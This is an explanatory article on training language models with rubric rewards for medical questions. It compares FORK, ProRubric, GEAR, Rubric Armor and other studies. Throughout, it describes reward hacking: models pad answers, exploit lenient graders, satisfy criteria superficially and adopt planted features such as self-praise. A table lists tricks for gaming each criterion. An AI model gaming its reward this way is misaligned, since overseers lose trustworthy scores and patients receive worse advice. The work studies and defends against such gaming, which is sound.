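Suppose an answer to the passenger has eight correct sentences and meets every criterion in its rubric. One sentence names the clot and gets a full point. Two advise going to hospital and get half a point each. Five explain remote causes that no criterion mentions. With a threshold of 0.5, three sentences pass, but the grader strikes out the second hospital sentence as a repetition. That leaves two necessary sentences out of eight, a precision of 25%. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is 0.40, and deleting the six surplus sentences would raise it to 1, whereas a reward based on coverage alone would give both versions full marks.

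Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several rewards. Each trained version answered medical questions, and GPT-5.4 compared its answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Wins over untrained model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
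| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Ryu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% comes from the best coverage-based reward they tried, and the standard one did worse. A reward based on the grader's overall preference won nearly as often as FORK, so FORK's clearer advantage is that it also kept most of the gain in coverage.

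To choose a grader, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 answers. The chosen grader's correlation with that verdict was 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity, though one other candidate did slightly better on necessity than on correctness. Sharing credit makes necessity easier to grade, because the grader matches sentences to criteria instead of deciding directly whether a sentence is needed. When the researchers went back to asking the grader directly, the win rate fell from 68.0% to 44.0%.

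They also tested the method by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone.

### Necessary to the rubric or to the person

That deletion test shows that the rubric didn't need the sentences, but a reader might have. If a rubric writer had worked from Reamy and colleagues' table and included a criterion for each of B's fifteen causes, every explanation in B would earn credit, and FORK would give the model no incentive to drop any of them. If no criterion mentioned transport, "don't drive yourself" would earn no credit and would lower precision. The question about the calf would also earn no credit unless the rubric had a criterion for asking. If the doctor and the passenger sent identical messages, the same rubric would apply to both.

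One example from Ryu and colleagues has this problem. Someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a cough medicine for it. The model trained on coverage repeatedly answers, signs off and starts again. The model trained with FORK gives a much shorter answer, but it still describes five classes of medicine. It warns that decongestants aren't recommended for people with high blood pressure, heart disease or prostate problems, but never asks whether this person has any of them.

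The ratings GPT-5.4 gave without the rubric are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 7, relevance was 5.95 for the untrained model, 4.05 after training on coverage and 5.87 after training with FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 with FORK. So FORK avoided nearly all the loss of relevance that coverage training caused, but it didn't make the answers more relevant than the untrained model's.

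Having physicians write the rubric wouldn't be enough to close the gap. When physicians rejudged 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions for Lyu and colleagues, they agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. Users' choices aren't a perfect guide to need either, since participants in Google's second study said they valued the long answers in which they had overlooked the questions. A more direct test would remove one sentence from an answer, show each version to a separate group of readers like the passenger, and compare what they believe and plan to do.

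## Whether scoring criteria can encode the difference

Even a reward that discourages unneeded sentences, such as FORK, relies on its rubric to define what an answer needs, so the criteria themselves may have to change. A sound answer puts the advice first, lists the causes in a sensible order, identifies the most likely one, gives a reason for each, and gives a firm verdict only where the evidence allows one. Each of these qualities is easy to turn into a criterion, but a model could satisfy the criterion without tailoring its answer to the case.

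| Quality | Criterion | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "Lists causes from most to least likely" | Sort all fifteen causes, or use one standard order for every chest pain |
| A stated favourite | "Says which cause is most likely" | Add a favourite to a padded list, or overclaim like answer C |
| Reasons | "Gives a reason for each cause" | Attach stock reasons, such as "pneumonia can hurt when you breathe" |
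| Advice first | "Opens with what to do" | Open every answer with "Go to an emergency department" |
| A warranted verdict | "Gives no firm verdict that the evidence doesn't support" | Never give a verdict, like answer D |

The criterion on reasons also encourages long answers, because every extra cause needs its own reason. The criterion on verdicts needs a second criterion that requires a firm answer when the evidence is strong, and someone then has to decide which of the two applies to each question.

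These tricks work because the criteria describe a format that suits any question. Criteria written for a particular case are harder to game. Suppose the rubric for the chest pain after the flight requires "says that embolism is the most likely cause", while the rubric for a mild ache over one rib penalises sending the person to hospital. A model that gives both people the same answer will lose points in one of the two cases.

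### Scoring the four answers

A 12-point rubric for the chest pain after the flight might give one point for each of the six causes named, two for saying that embolism is the most likely, and four for telling the person to go to an emergency department today.

Answer A names four causes and meets both of the other criteria, so it scores 10. Answer B names all six causes and gives the advice but does not identify the most likely cause, and it also scores 10. C scores 7, since calling the pain an embolism implies that embolism is the most likely cause, and D scores 0. Training on this rubric would therefore not favour A over B.

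One possible remedy is to change the aggregation, the way verdicts on separate criteria combine into one reward. The six names could form a single all-or-nothing item worth 6 points, and the favourite and the advice could form another. A would then get no points for names because it omits pericarditis and pneumothorax, and B would get none for its advice because it has no favourite. A and B would tie again, at 6, and C would also score 6.

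If the content changes as well, so that the item on names asks for "the two likeliest alternatives and dissection" (strain, pneumonia and a tear in the aorta), A scores 12 and B scores 6. The last change is to add a failure clause, a condition that voids an item whatever else the answer contains. If listing needless causes voids the item on names, B drops to 0.

Training might also produce a better version of B that adds the sentence "A clot is the likeliest" to the same fifteen explanations. The table includes this version and a version of the rubric that rewrites the item on names but still adds up the points, two for each required name.

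| Scoring | A | B | Amended B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, summed | 10 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Rewritten names, summed | 12 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Rewritten names, grouped | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Rewritten names, grouped, with failure clause | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Grouping alone doesn't separate A from B. Rewriting alone separates them by 2 points, and both changes together by 6, so both content and aggregation matter. But only the failure clause puts A ahead of the amended B.

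The last row scores B too low. B tells the patient to go to hospital but scores no higher than D. That advice is valuable even without a favourite, so the two criteria shouldn't have been grouped. If they were scored separately, B would score 4 and the other scores in that row would stay the same.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tested the effect of aggregation in training. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and medical questions with typically around 30 criteria each. The reward was the ordinary weighted sum.

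The experiment measured coverage by the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and appropriateness by the score on its consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which played no part in training. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly rather than burying it in text. A language model graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When sent only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both physician criteria for the case. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide, much as the panel had in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

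A test before training suggests why this happened. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test had almost no effect (+0.3). Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1-point gain from a paraphrase with the same meaning. If these effects add up, an answer that drops its main advice and names one more item would score about 6 points higher than the original.

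A weighted sum assigns each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency may earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision takes far more clinical judgement. A model optimized for the score therefore has an incentive to collect the easy points first.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. The groups follow the phases of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in a failure clause. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria and the failure clause doesn't apply.

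This changes what a single criterion is worth. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the expected reward rises with the probability $p_i$ of meeting criterion $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the weight of the group, $W$ is the total weight, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria carries half the total weight. If the other two criteria each hold 90% of the time, going from never meeting the third to always meeting it raises the expected reward by 0.41. If they hold only 10% of the time, the gain is 0.005. Under a plain sum it would be 0.17 in both situations.

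In one training question, a person has pain in the neck and abdomen after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: urgent care (59), the differential diagnosis (118), the expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the differential group if it gives only harmless explanations, omits the mechanism that links the two pains, or states a definite diagnosis. An answer like C would therefore fail the largest group.

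However, most of the failure clauses in this example penalize missing material. An answer fails the group on urgent care if it doesn't advise avoiding food and drink, the group on tests if it doesn't include scans of both regions, and the group on communication if it doesn't end with a summary. None of the clauses mentions needless causes, so a padded list that included the required items could still earn full marks.

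The edit test gives similarly mixed results. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by only 2.2 points, and adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2, less than one would want from a rubric meant to protect the main decision.

### What the controls show

The researchers then trained models under many variations, with three runs of each. The table gives the averages.

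| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
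| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher, which is a stronger reason to doubt that length is the whole problem.

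Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points the weighted sum lost. Having the grader read the whole checklist and then give one mark from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

Putting all the criteria in a single group gave similar appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage (33.5). With a single group, all the model's answers to a question received the same reward in about two thirds of cases, so the algorithm learned nothing from comparing them.

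ProRubric's recovery is also partial, since its score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 50.3 after 50 steps to 35.3 after 300 with ProRubric, and from 35.9 to 23.8 with the weighted sum. ProRubric may therefore mainly slow the decline. It still adds up points across its groups, so extra material in one group can make up for a failure in another.

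The choice of reward looks less decisive once a penalty is added for moving away from the original model. With the weighted sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With ProRubric, a moderate penalty gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5 in answers of about 4,900 characters, which is arguably a better compromise than ProRubric without a penalty.

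The other result comes from training the model to imitate sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score, instead of rewarding it for points. The imitating model reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Its scores fell more on medical and scientific exam questions, but in consultations it beat every model in the table trained with a rubric reward. Using a rubric to choose among six finished answers seems much safer than training a model to maximize its rubric score.

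### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the decline they found on incomplete rubrics, which reward content but omit many faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames adding up the scores for individual criteria. Its best evidence is that grouping the criteria was enough to recover 8.9 points, which missing criteria can't explain because the grouped rubric had exactly the same gaps as the original.

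But about two thirds of the loss remained, and another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that missing criteria explain some of it. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. ProRubric and the added criterion seem to repair largely separate faults, since ProRubric alone gained 10.8 points over the sum, the criterion alone gained 8.2, and the two together gained 17.1.

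The new criterion rewards nearly the same thing that the appropriateness score measures, so part of its gain comes from optimizing for that score. For this reason, the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. It also carried far more weight than an ordinary criterion, between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total. One lightly weighted criterion among thirty would probably have less effect.

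The result for a single overall mark is also harder to interpret than it looks. The criteria stayed the same, but a grader who gives one mark may lower it for rambling or poor emphasis even if no criterion mentions them. Replacing the sum with an overall mark may therefore also have made up for some of the rubric's omissions.

The two explanations complement each other. Summing the points lets a model miss the main decision and make up the points elsewhere, and gaps in the criteria let it pad the answer without losing points. This matches the invented rubric, where the amended B scored at least as high as A under every scoring method until a clause about needless causes filled the gap in the rubric.

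### When breadth is the goal

The same experiments covered science, general dialogue and writing, with four general criteria for appropriateness. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons that are still unclear.

Differences in the criteria explain part of the pattern. Many medical criteria are easy to meet by mentioning something. A science criterion may require deriving a threshold energy, so naming the concept doesn't earn the point. In science, 195 of 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for still gained 10.8 points in science, compared with 22.7 in medicine.

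Wording also mattered most in science. Neither changing the aggregation alone nor rewriting the criteria one by one recovered more than 3.2 points. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5 points.

On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum, at 61.1 against 62.9 for the smaller model and 64.9 against 65.8 for the larger. These questions often ask for a survey of a field, such as all the experimental methods researchers have used. ProRubric's answers summarised the main approaches and sometimes left out unusual ones. The literature reviewer who wanted every reported cause of chest pain would prefer a longer list that includes the unusual causes.

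A developer therefore can't use the same failure clause against long lists for every question. "Lists needless causes" should void an item for the frightened passenger but not for the reviewer, unless "needless" means something different in each rubric.

### Making credit depend on other criteria

Grouping treats every criterion in a group as equally necessary. A simpler approach marks a few criteria as essential and gives no reward to an answer that fails them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below half marks, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. Making the favourite and the advice essential in the original 12-point rubric would reduce B to 0 and leave A at 10 and C at 7. The amended B would still score 12 because it meets both criteria.

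*CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any criterion that guards against gaming. The criterion "Lists no cause without a reason to consider it in this case" would catch both versions of B. But a good answer would also get zero if the grader wrongly decided that it broke even one such criterion.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence between criteria gradual. Its method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a graph of which criteria depend on which. Some criteria are prerequisites for others. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong. Others determine whether a criterion applies at all, so a penalty for omitting a medical caveat counts only if the answer gives medical advice.

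The method adjusts the grader's score for each criterion by

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\left(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of each criterion $j$ that it depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that wouldn't apply.

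In the chest-pain rubric, credit for naming alternatives could depend strongly on whether the answer identifies a most likely cause. B would then earn 1 point for embolism, 0.2 for each of the other five causes and 4 for the advice, for a total of 6. A would stay at 10, C at 7 and D at 0. This ranking is more sensible than the one all-or-nothing grouping produces, because B keeps credit for sending the person to hospital. However, the amended B would still score 12.

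A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GEAR averaged 72.6 across benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 when trained with the ordinary sum. With a strict version of GEAR, in which a failed prerequisite removed all dependent credit, it averaged 64.0. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules discard valid partial credit when the grader makes mistakes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, all-or-nothing groups of criteria did better than the sum, so whether strictness helps probably depends on which criteria are linked and how reliable the grader is.

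They also tried writing the dependencies into the criteria and then adding up the points as usual. Averaged over two models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria alone thus achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain.

These are scores on benchmark rubrics, so they don't show whether GEAR reduces padding. In a blind comparison, people preferred its answers in 72.9% of non-tied pairs, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric. A graph also can't restore a criterion that the rubric's author left out.

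Weights can be misleading even without dependencies. When a grader can give partial credit, a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much its score rises when an answer satisfies it. Suppose "names pericarditis" has a weight of 1 and its score rises from 0.05 to 0.95, while "says which cause is likeliest" has a weight of 2 but its score rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 because the grader finds it ambiguous. Naming pericarditis then adds 0.9 points, while saying which cause is likeliest adds only 0.4.

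Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to remove this imbalance by rescaling each criterion. But the share of answer groups that one grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a weak signal also enlarges its noise. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better. However, their definition of a correct ranking assumes that an answer meeting more criteria is better. On the original chest-pain rubric, A meets six of the eight criteria and B meets seven, so a correct ranking by that definition would put B first.

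### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them in training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write an answer that earns full marks but does the task badly. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the supposed fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs up to seven times.

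One example is a question about the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics straight from a language model favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The strongest rival, the method in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scored 74.0%. It develops criteria that distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

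The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.36, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. Models trained on them also did well on difficult HealthBench questions, even though the training questions were general. For a 7-billion-parameter model, completeness rose from 13.6 to 18.4 and communication quality from 52.7 to 56.3. That is encouraging because training on coverage has often made answers more complete but less clear.

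This procedure may not catch the amended B. The answer earns 12 out of 12 on the original rubric, so it qualifies as an attack, but only if the judge also rates it as substantially failing the task. Both faults that Yang and colleagues illustrate are false statements, whereas everything in the amended B is true. The judge's instructions also tell it not to impose unsupported requirements, so it might accept fifteen accurate explanations as thorough. If the judge instead fails a good answer, that error can enter the repaired rubric.

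A general criterion against padding could help the judge. Ryu and colleagues scored necessity on a seven-point scale, giving the top mark only if removing any part would noticeably weaken the answer. The amended B would score badly on this scale, but C would score well because both of its short sentences contribute to the answer. The judge would therefore also need a criterion on certainty.

### Knowing how much certainty a case allows

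A criterion on certainty is hard to write in advance because whoever writes it must already know how much certainty the case allows. "Says that embolism is the most likely cause" is right for the passenger only because, on the evidence, the probability of embolism is 45% and that of strain is 25%. If pressing a sore spot reproduces the pain, strain becomes more likely, and the same criterion penalises the better answer. A clause that fails answers for listing needless causes also requires someone to have decided which causes are worth mentioning.

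Reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues used as the basis for their rubrics, may not supply this knowledge. If the reference for the passenger were only the eventual diagnosis, "pulmonary embolism", C could easily get full marks under the criteria, because the reference wouldn't include the fact that this diagnosis was only 45% likely given the message.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write suitable rubrics when the evidence doesn't support the requested conclusion. Its 169 tasks each include a question, a small set of documents, and a certificate stating which claims the documents allow. A model wrote a rubric from the question and documents without seeing the certificate. Another model then tried to write an answer that violated the certificate but scored at least as well as an honest one.

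One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no probability. The generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents supported no figure scored 36.

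Across 150 tasks, this kind of attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from the best of eleven models and 26% of those from the worst. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. When the best model was told to reward faithful use of the evidence, the attack's success rate on the difficult tasks fell from 36% to 22%, though that difference could be due to chance. The rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same attacks and scores, the success rate was 33%, 67% and 76% under three different checkers.

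When the rubrics followed the certificates, no attack succeeded on the 45 difficult tasks. This result is partly true by construction, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as violations. Still, it suggests that a rubric can reward the right degree of certainty once someone has determined it.

A rubric could also resist these attacks by rewarding every refusal to answer, which would favor answer D. Qin and colleagues therefore include 48 tasks that have a supported answer, 36 of which resemble the impossible tasks. A good rubric should reward a confident reply on all 48.

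Even the certificates needed correction. An early one, for a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, rejected an unsupported "yes" but accepted a confident "no". The evidence was too weak to support either answer, and one signal in it pointed towards a benefit, so Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate to reject both.

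## Whether graders can apply such criteria

Suppose a rubric writer has worked out how much certainty the chest-pain case allows and gives 2 points for "says that embolism is the most likely cause". Answer B discusses embolism ninth and doesn't rank the causes, so it should not get the points, but a careless grader sees embolism mentioned and awards them. On the original 12-point rubric, that mistake raises B's score from 10 to 12 and puts it ahead of A.

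### Errors that grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with graders of different quality to see how much such mistakes matter. On answers written before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

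| Training grader | Rejected in medicine | Rejected in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two thirds of the newly earned credit was for content that no panel model found in the answer.

The 83% agreement describes answers that had not yet been selected for the grader's mistakes. Training favours the answers that score highest, including those the grader overrated, so habits that fool the grader become more common. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the answers stopped improving. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, when the model trained with the strong grader had reached 31.6%. In models with 14 or 32 billion parameters instead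 of 7 billion, the share of new credits that were wrong still rose by about 25 percentage points.

A conventional test of the two graders would probably not have predicted this. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails, when their verdicts were compared with human experts' on about 3,200 medical criteria. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong grader, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own mistakes.

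Yang and colleagues saw a similar divergence in their *Rubric Dropout* experiments, though they also work mainly at Scale AI and also used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the same answers to hard HealthBench questions, the gap between the two graders' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points during training. Nearly all the error came from GPT-4o-mini giving credit that Sonnet would not. At the checkpoint they examined criterion by criterion, GPT-4o-mini refused credit that Sonnet would have given on at most 3.1% of criteria.

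Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per word, so developers use cheaper graders for the millions of verdicts that training needs. Yang and colleagues propose ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. Late in training, this raised the scores Sonnet gave by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The improvement is modest, since GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria for the largest model, down from 40%.

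Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns in training to satisfy the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have stopped training there. The method can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric.

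### Why loose matching favours long lists

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits and had language models describe and sort them. The examples below are invented to fit the chest-pain case.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names dissection and says how it affects treatment" gets credit for the name alone |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why waiting is dangerous" gets credit because the answer says to go today |
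| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Says that embolism is the most likely cause" gets credit for any discussion of embolism |

The grading instructions explicitly ruled out the error in the top row by requiring an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass it. The most common form of loose matching, accepting an answer because it is on the right topic, accounted for 21.1% of all wrong credits.

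A long list gives a grader more chances to make these mistakes. Suppose each cause in an answer has a 5% chance of resembling some unmet criterion closely enough to earn its points. An answer with four causes then has a 19% chance of getting undeserved credit at least once, while an answer with fifteen has a 54% chance. Neither answer loses anything for the causes that match no criterion. Loose matching therefore rewards breadth even when no criterion calls for it. It also undermines the criteria meant to stop padding, because those require something more exact than a mention.

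Some leniency comes from the grading instructions, which don't require an answer to contain every example when a criterion includes "such as" or "for example". An answer that names only embolism could therefore meet the criterion "dangerous causes such as embolism, pneumothorax and dissection". A rubric writer who wants all three has to drop "such as".

Better graders make fewer of these errors but seem to make the same kinds. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, yet the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for padding. When the experimenters added a harmless stock passage to answers, the measured bias was 0.547 for a very small grader and about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

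Graders tend to be wrong about the same answers, which limits how much it helps to have several of them vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Under the model in *When the Judge Changes*, a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts lowers that to 82%, only two points more than a single grader.

### Graders and hedged wording

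A grader also has to handle hedges fairly, or a criterion that asks for the right degree of certainty will be useless. Early evidence was discouraging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to responses without changing their content. The graders had the correct answer and only had to decide whether each response matched it. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct responses without hedges and 73.7% with them. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate hardly changed, while a small Llama model's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Human judges were right 87.3% of the time without the hedges and 87.0% with them.

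Wording may matter more when no correct answer is available. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models mark hedged and confident versions of answers to job-interview questions, with the same content in both versions. On a five-point scale, the hedged versions averaged 2.610 and the confident ones 3.276. When the models explained their hiring decisions, they cited too little detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although both versions contained the same detail. A developer who read those explanations might conclude that the candidates needed to say more.

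The problem persists in newer models. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a hedged style, and six models reviewed both versions. Every reviewer scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. GPT-5.5 was more consistent, giving both versions the same score 72% of the time. In follow-up tests on three of the models, all three gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident papers. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, so the hedges seem to account for most of the score gap.

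Graders in general also don't seem to have become much less biased since GPT-4o. Across the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language model from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

Marking down a hedge can be reasonable. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a grader that can't check the facts could treat a hedge as weak evidence of a mistake. This doesn't justify the graders of 2024, which had the correct answer, but it may partly justify the paper reviewers. The hedged rewrites contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a paper that hedges a solid result understates it.

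None of these experiments tested whether graders can recognise a hedge that fits the evidence. The passenger has a 45% probability of a clot, so "the most likely cause is a clot" is better than "this is a clot", but the plain statement would be better if the probability were 99%. A proper test would vary both the wording and the strength of the evidence, then check whether the grader's preference reverses.

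### Many causes, each stated flatly

A reward for breadth and a bias against hedges might seem to pull in opposite directions, since someone who names many possible causes ought to sound unsure about each. In a score that adds up separate criteria, they can reinforce each other. Suppose each cause named is worth a point, and the grader credits a flatly stated cause 95% of the time but a hedged one only 80% of the time. The expected points are:

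| Causes named | Each cause hedged | Each cause stated flatly |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Six | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Adding causes and removing hedges both raise the score, so an answer that states six causes without hedging scores highest. No criterion compares the statements with one another, so the answer loses no points if they are inconsistent.

A model can write such a list without contradicting itself, because it can describe the diseases instead of the patient. For example, it can write, "Pericarditis causes sharp pain on breathing. Pneumonia causes sharp pain on breathing." Both sentences are true and sound authoritative, but neither indicates how likely this patient is to have the disease.

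The answer might still end with a general disclaimer, since disclaimers improved most in the strong-grader run. Training could thus remove the hedges that distinguish one cause from another and add a caution that fits every answer.

The evidence for this combined effect is indirect, since the experiments on rubric training didn't count hedges on individual claims before and after. Models may lean this way even without such training. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and that they were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, conditions much like the passenger's.

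### Planting a bias to see when gaming starts

CHERRL, the environment in which Wang and colleagues planted biases in a grader, could test this directly. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, a second checks for a planted feature, and the reward is the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The experimenters record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls. They date the start of gaming to the point when the gap between the total and the rubric score has widened and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

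Wang and colleagues planted four features: favoured words, self-praise, phrases of blessing and a fixed format. They trained a small model with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, which made eight settings. Gaming appeared in six of them. On the health questions, it began at about step 68 for blessings, step 91 for favoured words and step 460 for self-praise. It never appeared for blessings in instruction-following or for the format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced the features too rarely in those two settings for training to reinforce them.

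Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly, except with the fixed format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Gaming could also seriously hurt performance. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

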